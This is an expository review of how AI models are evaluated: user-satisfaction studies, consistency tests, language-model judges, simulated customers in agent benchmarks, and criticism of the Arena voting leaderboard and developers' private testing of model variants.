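Voters on crowd-feedback sites often leave after one answer. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) instead had people hold a ten-minute spoken conversation with one of seven voice models, assigned at random. The 776 participants were native English speakers in the United States, recruited through Prolific. In 40% of the conversations, the participant had to get something done, such as booking a flight or sending a message. Another 40% had another kind of set goal, and the rest were free conversation. Participants then rated their overall satisfaction and four other qualities on a six-point scale.

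The researchers had also run the models on about 16,000 benchmark items covering 40 tasks. The average benchmark score correlated at 0.85 with overall satisfaction. This correlation is calculated from the scores rather than the ranks, so one extreme model can change it a lot. Leaving out Ultravox, which came last on both measures, lowers it to 0.72.

Models with the same benchmark score could differ in how well they satisfied people. GPT-4o-audio-preview and Qwen3-Omni both scored 0.575, but participants gave GPT-4o-audio-preview an average rating of 4.98 out of 6 and Qwen3-Omni 4.21. They also preferred a version of GPT-4o mini, which scored only 0.498, to Qwen3-Omni.

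Participants' comments suggest what the benchmarks missed. Among complaints, 43% mentioned robotic speech, 19% a stilted conversation and 17% answers that went on too long, while only 9% mentioned poor speech recognition. RSI Arena's visitors rewarded long answers, but they could skim the text, which listeners can't do. However, the number of complaints about a problem is a poor guide to how much it matters. Of the four qualities that participants rated separately, naturalness had the weakest link with overall satisfaction, and success with the task had the strongest. The best-liked model also drew the most complaints about delays.

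Random assignment makes this a fairer comparison than votes from whoever visits a site. But the participants were paid, and most were doing tasks the researchers had given them.

### Right once and right every time

An average score also doesn't show how a model does when someone repeats a question or rewords it slightly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five leading models had got it wrong in four tries and at least three of four people then solved it with pen and paper. Each remaining question has three close variants, making 136 families of four.

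Every model answered each question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure.

If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 right in 61% of families (0.97^16). The best models did better because some of their mistakes were on the same question every time. Yet failing one version of a question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. In most of the families where a leading model made any mistake, it answered the other three versions correctly on all six tries.

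Users would therefore find it hard to learn from experience when to trust a model. If the chatbot correctly reads the dose from the parent's photograph of a medicine syringe, that gives only limited assurance that it will read the next photograph correctly when it is taken from another angle. How hard a task seems to people is also a poor guide to whether a model will get it right. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and found it easy to count objects, which models often got wrong.

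The designers chose questions that some model had already answered incorrectly, so the 86% does not estimate reliability in ordinary use. More than half of the questions include an image, and visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. The leading models were more consistent on text. There is no comparable human figure, because nobody asked the human testers to repeat their answers. They were right 91% of the time on a single try at the original questions.

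Benchmark scores can also make models look worse than they are. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists checked six physics benchmarks. Most of the answers they checked that had been marked wrong involved an unclear question or an error in the answer key or grading. After they corrected or removed the faulty items, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one set of questions rose from 47% to 79%.

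### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks only as a way to rank models, so his argument allows for misleading scores. *Humanity's First Exam* gives it some support. Requiring 16 correct answers widened the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 from 6.6 points to 29.4, but only two pairs of adjacent models swapped places in the ranking of all 18.

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt concludes that benchmarks must have been useful in some way, because AI made real progress even though researchers put the test questions online and competed over them for years. Statisticians would have kept the questions secret, and by the usual theory the results should have become worthless. For example, researchers tried out designs on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, before moving up to ImageNet. Later checks found that popular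 models ranked in largely the same order on both datasets.

This is a good argument for using benchmarks to choose between research methods. Hardt's doubts about language models rest partly on voting theory. He compares a test that combines many tasks to an election, with the tasks as voters and the models as candidates, and argues that the more varied the tasks are, the more an irrelevant change can disturb the overall ranking. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) sums up his view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

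The results from RSI Arena fit his doubts. The assistant that ranked first on AIME ranked fifth on the 12 benchmarks together and eighth with voters. Hardt attributes such cases to unequal preparation, and Muse Spark 1.3 had given its assistant the kind of training that helps in a mathematics competition.

### Reweighting questions to predict preferences

Gutierrez and colleagues found their weights for benchmark questions by trial and error. A model's new score is the weighted sum of its results. For every pair of models in which one is preferred, a program then calculates a penalty:

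penalty = log(1 + e^-(score of preferred model - score of other model))

The penalty is 0.13 if the preferred model is ahead by 2 and 2.13 if it is behind by 2. The program adjusts the weights to minimize the total penalty, and the researchers test those weights on models left out of the fitting.

A simpler method, using only the one task out of 52 that best matched the preferences, achieved part of the gain from weighting. Among the largest models, it ordered 62% to 69% of pairs correctly, compared with 62% to 78% for the weighted questions. An evaluator who knows what users want may do fairly well by choosing a relevant test.

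The method needed about 5,000 questions as well as the roughly 1,000 models. Twenty well-chosen models would have been enough, but the researchers could identify them only afterwards. Weighting also worked poorly when the ordinary scores were almost unrelated to the preferences. More fundamentally, Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who already has a reliable preference ranking has less need of a benchmark to predict it. The weights would be most useful for judging new models before people have rated them, but by Goodhart's law they may stop working once developers train for them.

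Gan and colleagues tried a similar method with ratings from people instead of reward models. They fitted weights to 100 of their benchmark items and reported a correlation of 0.98 with satisfaction, up from 0.85. That figure is too high because, in each round, they fitted the weights to six of the seven models and then calculated the correlation over all seven, including the six whose ratings they had already used. They acknowledge this, and report that on unseen models alone the weighted items still did better than the unweighted ones, except in the smallest sets. The result is promising but needs repeating, since the study included only seven models.

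### Whether benchmarks should agree with votes

A low correlation with votes is evidence that a benchmark measures something badly only if the votes measure the same thing better. AIME tests whether a model can solve hard mathematics problems, and most visitors to RSI Arena asked about something else. The correlation of 0.10 between AIME scores and their votes shows that AIME is a poor way to choose a general assistant for those visitors, but AIME may still measure mathematical ability well.

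How well votes work as a standard depends on what people can judge from the answer itself. Someone who wants a friendlier version of their own email can read the result and decide whether to send it. The user's own preference is close to the right measure for requests like this, which are a large part of what people use ChatGPT for. It is a better measure than a visitor's vote on an email they never meant to send.

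For a question of fact, a correct answer key is more reliable than a vote. Neither is enough for the parent's question, because what matters is the child's health, so some researchers run randomised trials. Outcomes are easier to record for simpler tasks. When a participant in Gan and colleagues' study asked a voice assistant to book a flight, the system could check whether the flight had been booked.

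Votes also miss faults that voters' questions don't expose. After the second stage of RSI Arena, MiniMax M3.1 Flash's assistant had gained 68 rating points on NVIDIA's version, but its score on a test of how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests had also risen, from 2.6 to 24.5.

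## Tests that use language models as judges and simulated users

A program with an answer key can't judge an edited email or answer a chatbot's follow-up question, such as how much a child is drinking. Test designers increasingly use language models for both jobs, as judges that grade the answers and as simulated users that play the person in the conversation. These tests resemble real use more than an exam does, but their results are a good guide to it only if the judges' grades match users' reactions and the simulated users behave as people do.

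### How a model grades an answer

To set up an automated judge, a designer writes a prompt that contains the conversation, the answer to grade and the standard to apply. The prompt also specifies a fixed form for the verdict, such as a single word, so that a program can tally thousands of verdicts. The judge may label an answer good or bad, score it on a scale, or mark it against a list of criteria. For a pairwise comparison, the prompt contains two answers. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had their judge write out its reasons before choosing answer A, answer B or a tie.

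Earlier research had found that judges can favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, because it is long, or because the judge model itself wrote it. Position is the easiest bias to deal with. Don-Yehiya and colleagues put the two answers in random order, so a preference for the first answer couldn't consistently help one side.

### Judges and users' reactions

*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model judges against the reactions of real users. It asked 26 models to predict how the user had reacted to each of 2,000 exchanges from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant. Half of the reactions were positive and half were negative.

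The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 75.3% of the time. It recognised 89.1% of the good exchanges but only 61.5% of the bad ones. All 26 models were better at recognising good exchanges than bad ones. DeepSeek V3 recognised almost every good exchange but only 11.6% of the bad ones. Its overall accuracy was 55.6%, compared with the 50% it would have scored by calling every exchange good.

A lenient judge raises scores and also brings them closer together. If g is the true share of good answers, Claude Opus 4.7 would report:

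share judged good = 0.891 × g + 0.385 × (1 - g)

The 0.385 is the share of bad answers that the judge mistakes for good ones. A chatbot with 60% good answers would score 69%, and one with 50% would score 64%, so the 10-point difference would shrink to 5. With DeepSeek V3 as the judge, the scores would be 95% and 94%. The better chatbot would still come first, as long as the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for both.

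Some judges favor models from their own families, which makes that doubtful. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave models from their own families win rates of 75% to 84%, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave its own family win rates of 10.6% to 41.2%. Scores for single answers also varied with the judge. A Gemini judge rated 93.3% of DeepSeek-R1's answers as good, while a judge that Hong and colleagues trained on users' feedback rated 39.5% as good.

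Hong and colleagues suspect that the models missed bad exchanges because many of the answers were tiresome or insensitive rather than false. The most common fault was excessive length. A judge could mark every statement in a four-paragraph reply about a fever as correct and miss that the parent stopped reading halfway through.

Models judged worse when the grading was more detailed. Three leading models recognised between 43% and 59% of the bad exchanges when they used rating scales, and between 20% and 42% when they used detailed criteria. Asking models to describe the user before judging the answer raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points. The judge trained on about 17,000 exchanges with user feedback reached an overall accuracy of 77.2%, barely above Claude Opus 4.7, but it recognised 72.4% of the bad exchanges.

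Perfect accuracy may be impossible, because people rarely say what they think of an answer. In a sample of 40,000 conversations, Hong and colleagues found that users pressed the dislike button 65 times and repeated a question 10,337 times. The researchers therefore also inferred dissatisfaction from behaviour, for example when the next message arrived too soon for the user to have read the answer. Some of these inferences must be wrong. But language models had screened the bad examples for severity and credibility, so the test cases were probably clearer than average. All the users were customers of one Chinese-language product and had agreed to share their logs. Users may also dislike an answer that was good for them because they didn't want to hear it.

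### Errors that judges miss

Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave a judge pairs of answers in which only one was right. They started with 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and strong answers to them. A language model then inserted four kinds of error into the answers, one at a time. One error removed the condition from a database command that deletes inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account.

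When the judge compared an original answer with its damaged copy, it preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time for every kind of error. The researchers then had a model revise each damaged answer twice, once with a simulated user's comment on what was wrong and once without. They also ran the experiment on 1,000 complaints from real conversations. In some cases only the revision that used the comment fixed the problem, and a good judge should always prefer that one. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, often didn't:

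| Source of the problem | Model revising the answer | Fixed without the comment | Fixed with the comment | Judge preferred the only version that fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted error | Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real complaint | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaint | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The last column counts ties as failures, so if the judge scores 34%, the other 66% includes ties as well as wrong answers. These figures also don't measure the judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs. The 55%, for instance, comes from 205 cases, out of 2,000, that a strong model couldn't fix without help.

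The judge could spot a planted error when the two answers were otherwise the same. After a full revision, the answers differed in many ways, and the judge tended to reward improvements in style. Judges did worst on problems they couldn't solve themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it chose the right revision 88% of the time if it could fix the error without the comment, and 72% if it needed the comment.

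The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real complaints. A language model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its agreement with human checkers was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People might not have been better than the judge at choosing between the revisions. In a small trial, the annotators found the answers too long and too specialised to compare reliably. Users have an advantage over both judges and annotators because they know what they were trying to do.

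### How a model plays the customer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of how well AI agents, models that can operate software tools, handle customer service. A simulated user acts as the customer in 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

Each task begins with an instruction that only the simulated customer receives. In one task, the customer is Daiki Johnson, who wants to return an air purifier. A language model turns the instruction into messages, one at a time. The agent gets the shop's rules and a set of tools for searching and changing a database of customers and orders. It has to learn everything else by asking. In this case it asks for a name and ZIP code, uses a tool to look up the order, checks that the customer wants to return only the air purifier, and uses another tool to record the return.

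When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final version. If the agent has returned the wrong item, the two differ and the agent fails. If the agent was supposed to give the customer certain information, the program also searches the agent's messages for it. The result is pass or fail, and the customer's opinion of the service doesn't affect it. Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task.

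*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a set of phone support tasks in which the simulated customer has a mock phone and must change its settings. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points higher when it could operate everything itself than when it had to guide the customer, and o4-mini's was 25 points higher. Agents also did better when the simulated customer was a 41-year-old office administrator who used a phone every day than when it was a retired librarian who got flustered.

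The simulated customer can make mistakes, such as asking for something that contradicts its instructions. Barres and colleagues had two people read each of 200 conversations. The customer made errors in 40% of the shop conversations and 47% of the airline ones, and the errors made the task impossible in 12% and 13% of conversations, respectively. Both rates were lower with the mock phone, which limited what the customer could do: 16% of those conversations had errors, and 6% had errors that made the task impossible. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline test also lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, such as incorrect answer keys.

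According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the maintained version of τ-bench has been called τ³-bench since March 2026. Newer tests such as *T1-Bench* (2026) still have a language model write the customer's messages, and medical tests such as *AgentClinic* similarly use simulated patients.

### People in place of the simulator

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 original tasks with people as customers. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific and collected three conversations per task. They also ran the same tasks with 31 language models as simulated customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent in every conversation.

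The person who played the customer Daiki Johnson typed little more than a name and ZIP code when the agent asked for them, and needed eight messages to complete the return. GPT-4o played the same customer, wrote polite, complete sentences, and finished in three messages. These differences were typical. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15.3% contained a word such as "please" or "thanks", compared with 49% of GPT-4o's.

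Zhou and colleagues combined many such comparisons into an index of likeness to people. For each type of behaviour, they calculated:

likeness = 100 × 2 × (smaller value)/(sum of the two values)

The politeness figures give 100 × 2 × 15.3/64.3, or about 48. The index averages six scores: four for behaviour, one for whether the agent succeeds about as often as it does with people, and one for how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when the researchers compared groups of participants with one another. DeepSeek-V3.1 was furthest from people in writing style, where it scored 45 and people scored 87. It scored 88 for emotional or accusing language and changes of plan, close to people's 94.

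The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human users. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Its success rate was below 63.6% with four models trained specifically to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues attributed this to those models' poor grasp of the instructions.

Telling a simulator to act more like a person had mixed results. On 50 tasks, the researchers asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and get annoyed at mistakes. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the simulator became too hesitant, used even more dashes and showed less emotion. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

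Participants also rated the agent, and their ratings often conflicted with the database check. They considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check. Some of the answer keys were faulty, but the check may still have been right in many of these cases, because a customer can't see the shop's records and may leave happy after the agent has broken a rule or refunded the wrong amount. Conversations that passed and those that failed received almost the same ratings for efficiency and overall quality, so the pass rate is a poor measure of how people experienced the service.

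When GPT-5.1 filled in the same questionnaire, it rated the agent higher than people did, by 18% of the scale for overall performance and 55% for how human the agent seemed. It rated the agent slightly lower than people did on task completion.

### Measuring calibration

An average success rate can be right even when a simulator is wrong about every kind of task, as in these invented figures:

| Tasks | Success with simulated users | Success with people | Difference |
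|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0% | 30% | 30 points |
| Moderate | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Easy | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 20 points |

The calibration error is the average size of the differences, whatever their direction. It is 20 points in this example, although the two overall success rates are equal. If people attempt some levels more often than others, those levels count for more:

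calibration error = sum of (share of attempts at a level × size of the difference at that level)

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used this measure in a study with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They ran each of τ-bench's shop tasks five times, with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each possible success rate, from zero to five successes out of five. Each participant played the customer in four of these 18 tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent.

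This choice of tasks fixed the average success rate with simulated users at 50%. For White Americans who spoke Standard American English, the success rate was 50.6%, close to the simulated rate, but the calibration error was 11.7 points. For Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English, the success rate was 39.4% and the calibration error was 20.3 points. This gap in success remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, where the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people.

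Outside the United States, the researchers recruited only people aged 18 to 34. The agent's success rate was 46.2% with Indian participants, 43.5% with Kenyans and 43.7% with Nigerians, and chance could explain the differences between countries. The calibration errors ranged from 15.6 to 18.9 points, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English in the same age group. A developer who tested only with the simulated customer would not have seen that the agent served some groups worse than others.

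The choice of simulator also affected the results. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 9-point difference that could easily separate two agents on a leaderboard.

### Inflated scores and underestimates

Zhou and colleagues concluded that simulated customers make the test too easy. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers make some tasks too easy and others too hard. Among US participants, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers. On the hardest tasks, where it had failed all five times with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people.

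The results conflict less than they seem to. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the overall success rate was 45.2% with US participants and 50% with simulated customers, so their simulator was also somewhat too easy on average. Zhou and colleagues' main figures are averages over all tasks, which could hide underestimates on a few hard ones. The two studies also used different agents, and only Zhou and colleagues included airline tasks.

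Luck probably accounts for part of the underestimate. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance (0.8^5) of failing five times in a row, so some tasks in the hardest group were probably easier than they looked. Errors by the simulated customer could also have contributed, since a customer who keeps asking for the wrong thing makes an easy task impossible. Luck explains the overestimate on moderate tasks less convincingly. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent succeeded on 67.8% of all shop tasks, so a group that scored 60% in five runs should have stayed near that level in further runs. With people as customers, the group's success rate was 39%.

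### A simulated user with fixed answers

The best evidence for simulated users comes from *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), which has a more tightly controlled design. It consists of 516 tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Amazon and Spotify. Each task leaves out something the agent needs to know. For example, a user might ask the agent to return "the shirt I bought last week" when the order history contains several shirts.

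The simulated user has a short list of questions and answers, such as which shirt to return. When the agent asks something, the language model playing the user checks whether the question matches one on the list. If it does, the model gives the listed answer in its own words. Otherwise it avoids answering, for example by telling the agent to decide for itself. The researchers read 312 of these replies and judged whether a person with the same knowledge would have answered similarly. Four of them (1.3%) failed.

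Results also varied less with the choice of simulator than in Seshadri and colleagues' study. An agent running on GPT-5.5 completed 39.2%, 41.8% and 44.5% of the tasks with three different models simulating the user.

This is good evidence that the simulated user follows its script, and it makes the test a fair measure of whether an agent asks the right questions. It doesn't show how often the agent would succeed with real customers. The reviewers checked replies one at a time, and replies that are each plausible can still be unrepresentative as a group. Suppose one customer in seven says thank you. A simulator that says it every time would pass every check, because any single customer might have said it, but simulated users would say thank you seven times as often as real ones. To detect this, researchers have to compare how often each behaviour occurs among simulated users and among people,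 as Zhou and colleagues did.

The check also assumed that the user knows the answer and gives it when asked, but people forget, misread the question or give up. If a script for the fever conversation included how much the child had drunk, a simulated parent would report it correctly every time, while a real parent may not have kept track.

In another experiment, *AppWorld-UL* put all of the user's answers in the agent's instructions, and GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 41.8% to 78.1%. When the simulated user refused to answer anything, it was 12.8%. A simulator that volunteers more information than people do could therefore greatly raise an agent's score.

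Running more simulated conversations wouldn't correct the problem, because if one model plays every customer, its habits appear in all of them.

### Cheap comparisons between agents

Developers have a strong practical reason to use simulated customers. Barres and colleagues could run all 279 of their tasks once for about $40. Seshadri and colleagues gave participants 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that pace, people would need about 44 hours to do 279 tasks. A developer who changes an agent every few days couldn't repeat a test that long for each version.

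Inflated scores can still rank agents correctly if every agent gains about equally. Neither study could test this, because each had people talk to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

### Paid people playing a part

The researchers in both studies paid people to act out a task, so the participants were not end users either. The person playing Daiki Johnson had no air purifier to return and lost nothing if the refund went wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from having a real need. They also used a language model to screen out conversations in which participants played their parts poorly, so even the human results depended partly on an automated judge.

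People playing customers could be easier or harder to serve than real ones. A participant with nothing at stake may accept a wrong answer that a customer would dispute. But participants must work from unfamiliar instructions, while customers know their own address and what they want to send back. Seshadri and colleagues traced 62% of the failures in 45 failed conversations with people to the participant alone, compared with 40% to the simulated customer in a matching set. Some of those participants may have misread their instructions, a mistake real customers couldn't make.

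## Studies of leaderboards built on volunteer votes

Visitors to a voting website ask their own questions, unlike paid study participants who act out an assigned task, such as returning an air purifier. Developers use Arena, the largest of these sites, to test models before release. Researchers have studied both the votes and how companies use them.

### Arena in late 2026

Chatbot Arena moved to its own site as LMArena in September 2024 and became Arena in early 2026. The encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)* lists models that appeared there under code names before their release, including OpenAI's GPT-5 ("summit").

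LMArena, now a business, announced $150 million of investment in January 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that by June the company's paid evaluation service was earning at a rate of $100 million a year. Every major AI lab uses the leaderboard, so the company presumably has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the developers it ranks. Arena (2026) says it has more than 10 million monthly users and has collected over 82 million votes across its rankings of text, images, video and code.

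Arena's text ranking covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes on 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with a rating of 1,527, and the tenth model had 1,501. By the rating formula, voters would choose the first over the tenth only about 54% of the time, so someone choosing among the top ten could reasonably choose by price instead.

Arena used to let models share a rank when their margins of error overlapped. It now gives every model its own rank and adds a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks the model could hold given all the models' margins. Arena finds the best possible rank by counting the models whose lowest plausible rating is above this model's highest, then adding one. In Arena's table from autumn 2026, the fourth model had a rating of 1,507, give or take 6, so its highest plausible rating was 1,513. Only two models had a lowest plausible rating above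 that, so its best possible rank was third, and its worst was tenth.

Since May 2026 the ratings have also included votes from people who came to chat with one model rather than to compare two. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site turns 10% of these chats into a comparison partway through. These voters are closer to end users because they are usually in the middle of a task, and their requests tend to be longer and harder. They also favour the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they were already talking to. Arena estimates each bias and removes it when fitting the ratings.

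### Who votes and what they ask

Nobody has a good description of Arena's voters. Its founders expected mostly hobbyists and researchers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a user base that leans towards developers. It gives the example of an early set of 33,000 Arena conversations, which included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

The prompts fit that description. In November 2026, 3.1 million text votes, a third of the total, were on requests that Arena (2026) classes as software and IT. That proportion is about eight times programming's share of ChatGPT messages. The two categories are defined somewhat differently, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

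A few people cast a large share of the votes. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) found that 115 of the 13,383 people in the early Arena conversations had voted at least 25 times. They made up less than 1% of users but wrote about a fifth of the prompts, an average of 59 each.

Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A ranking that pools votes from several years therefore combines judgments of quite different requests.

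Many prompts on Arena are repeats. Among 197,217 one-turn conversations with models from Cohere, a Canadian AI company, between November 2024 and April 2025, about 20% of prompts duplicated or nearly duplicated another from the same month. Some were famous trick questions, such as how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Since July 2025, Arena has limited the number of copies of its most common prompts, which removes around 10% of votes.

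Most votes also follow a single exchange. For the leading models, Arena counts about one vote in seven as coming from a conversation with more than one turn. A conversation in which a parent asks about a fever and then answers the chatbot's questions would be in that minority, and parents may not use Arena for this at all.

### Private tests and shares of the data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the most detailed criticism of Arena. Singh and colleagues combined data from several sources, covering 2 million comparisons and 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. The team began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its competitors.

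The main finding of "The Leaderboard Illusion" is that a developer could privately test several versions of an unreleased model on Arena under code names, see how each scored, and publish only the version it liked. By sampling comparisons between January and March 2025, the researchers traced 27 such versions to Meta, all in the month before it released Llama 4. They traced 10 to Google and none to any university. Another 16 Meta versions were on Arena's separate ranking for questions about images.

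Private tests also give developers data, because they receive the prompts that voters send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 models with downloadable weights from many developers. Part of the difference arose because Arena showed some models more often than others. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of all comparisons, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. Arena also added to the difference by retiring models. It had officially retired 47, but the researchers found 205 that it had almost stopped showing.

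To find out what the data is worth, they trained the same small model three times, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. They then tested the results on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge and a model from Meta as the opponent:

| Share of training examples from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
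| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The "112%" gain for which the paper is often quoted is relative. It describes a rise of 26 percentage points, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of school and professional subjects, did not improve. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of a test instead of a general skill. The evidence for overfitting is weaker than the evidence for the gain, because a model can become much better at answering open questions without learning more of the facts that MMLU tests.

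### What Arena replied and changed

Arena published a list of corrections. It objected that the 112% gain was measured with a fixed set of prompts and an automated judge, not human votes, and so does not establish an effect on Arena ratings. This is correct, since nobody voted on the three models' answers. The experiment still makes a gain on Arena likely, because ArenaHard's prompts come from Arena and its results had closely followed Arena's ranking.

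Arena also rejected a figure of 8.8% for the share of open models and gave 40.9% instead. The paper's figure of just under 9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for models with downloadable weights gives 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

Arena replied to the charge of favouritism that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that large labs submit more because they build more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI. Arena answered the criticism about an "unstated policy" by pointing to rules that LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, had published in March 2024. Those rules allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously. But Arena also promised to "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the rules had left this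 unclear.

Arena did not dispute that it showed some models more often. It said it favoured the best ones, whoever made them, because visitors enjoy the site more that way.

The programmer Simon Willison thought Arena's first response avoided the main issue. Arena had stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison answered that a company could still submit dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and keep the other scores unpublished.

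In June 2025 LMArena began a public list of retired models and promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to release all the votes behind the leaderboard from that July. The ratings now give less weight to each vote on models that appear often. Since September 2025, a model that was on Arena before its release carries a "preliminary" label until enough new votes come in. In April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still mentioned showing new and leading models more often, but the current version of the policy omits those words.

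Singh and colleagues' first two recommendations were to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. Arena has adopted neither. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may test multiple versions and withdraw them, and they receive the results privately, along with conversation data to help them improve their models.

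### The best of 27

How much can a developer gain by picking the highest score? Suppose all 27 versions are equally good. Each still gets a slightly different rating, because chance decides which voters and prompts it meets. For a model that wins about half its comparisons, the standard error of the rating, which is the typical size of this random error, is roughly:

standard error = 347/√(number of votes)

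With 2,000 votes, the standard error of a model's rating is about 8 points. If 27 ratings differ only by chance and follow a bell curve, the highest is on average 2 standard errors above the mean, or about 16 points too high. An extra 16 points is enough to move a model past several others in a crowded table, but it corresponds to winning 52% of comparisons instead of 50%.

Arena itself estimated a gain of around 11 points for the best of 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. The rough formula gives a similar figure, 14 points.

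This error affects the leaderboard only if the published rating uses the same votes that picked the winner. If Arena discarded those votes and started again, the new rating would be correct on average. If it keeps them and adds new ones, the error shrinks from 16 points to 8 after another 2,000 votes and to less than 2 after another 18,000. Arena was therefore right that the bias fades, but it used to list a model once it had 2,000 votes counted from the start of testing, so the launch-day rating, published when most people were looking, could contain the whole error. The "preliminary" label warns readers about the error but doesn't remove it.

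In a small experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted one Cohere model to Arena twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena objected that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. They did overlap, as expected for identical models, but a developer could still have published the higher score.

The researchers' simulation gave a much larger gain, about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text and about 100 points from 10 in a summary box. Arena correctly replied that these numbers depend entirely on how much the simulated versions were assumed to vary. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires the versions' ratings to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, over three times the random error after 2,000 votes.

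If versions do differ that much, though, about 46 of the 50 points would remain after any number of new votes, because voters would truly prefer the chosen version. Two versions of another Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, which suggests that sizeable differences are possible, although chance could explain some of that gap. Arena argues that the purpose of a good benchmark is to help developers find their best version. Whether this is good for users depends on whether the version voters like best also serves users best, and more votes from the same voters can't show that.

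### Llama 4 and the pull of style

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, soon after its 27 private tests. One of the models, Llama 4 Maverick, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Arena leaderboard. But Meta released a different version of Maverick to the public, so developers who downloaded it because of its rank got a model that Arena's voters had not judged.

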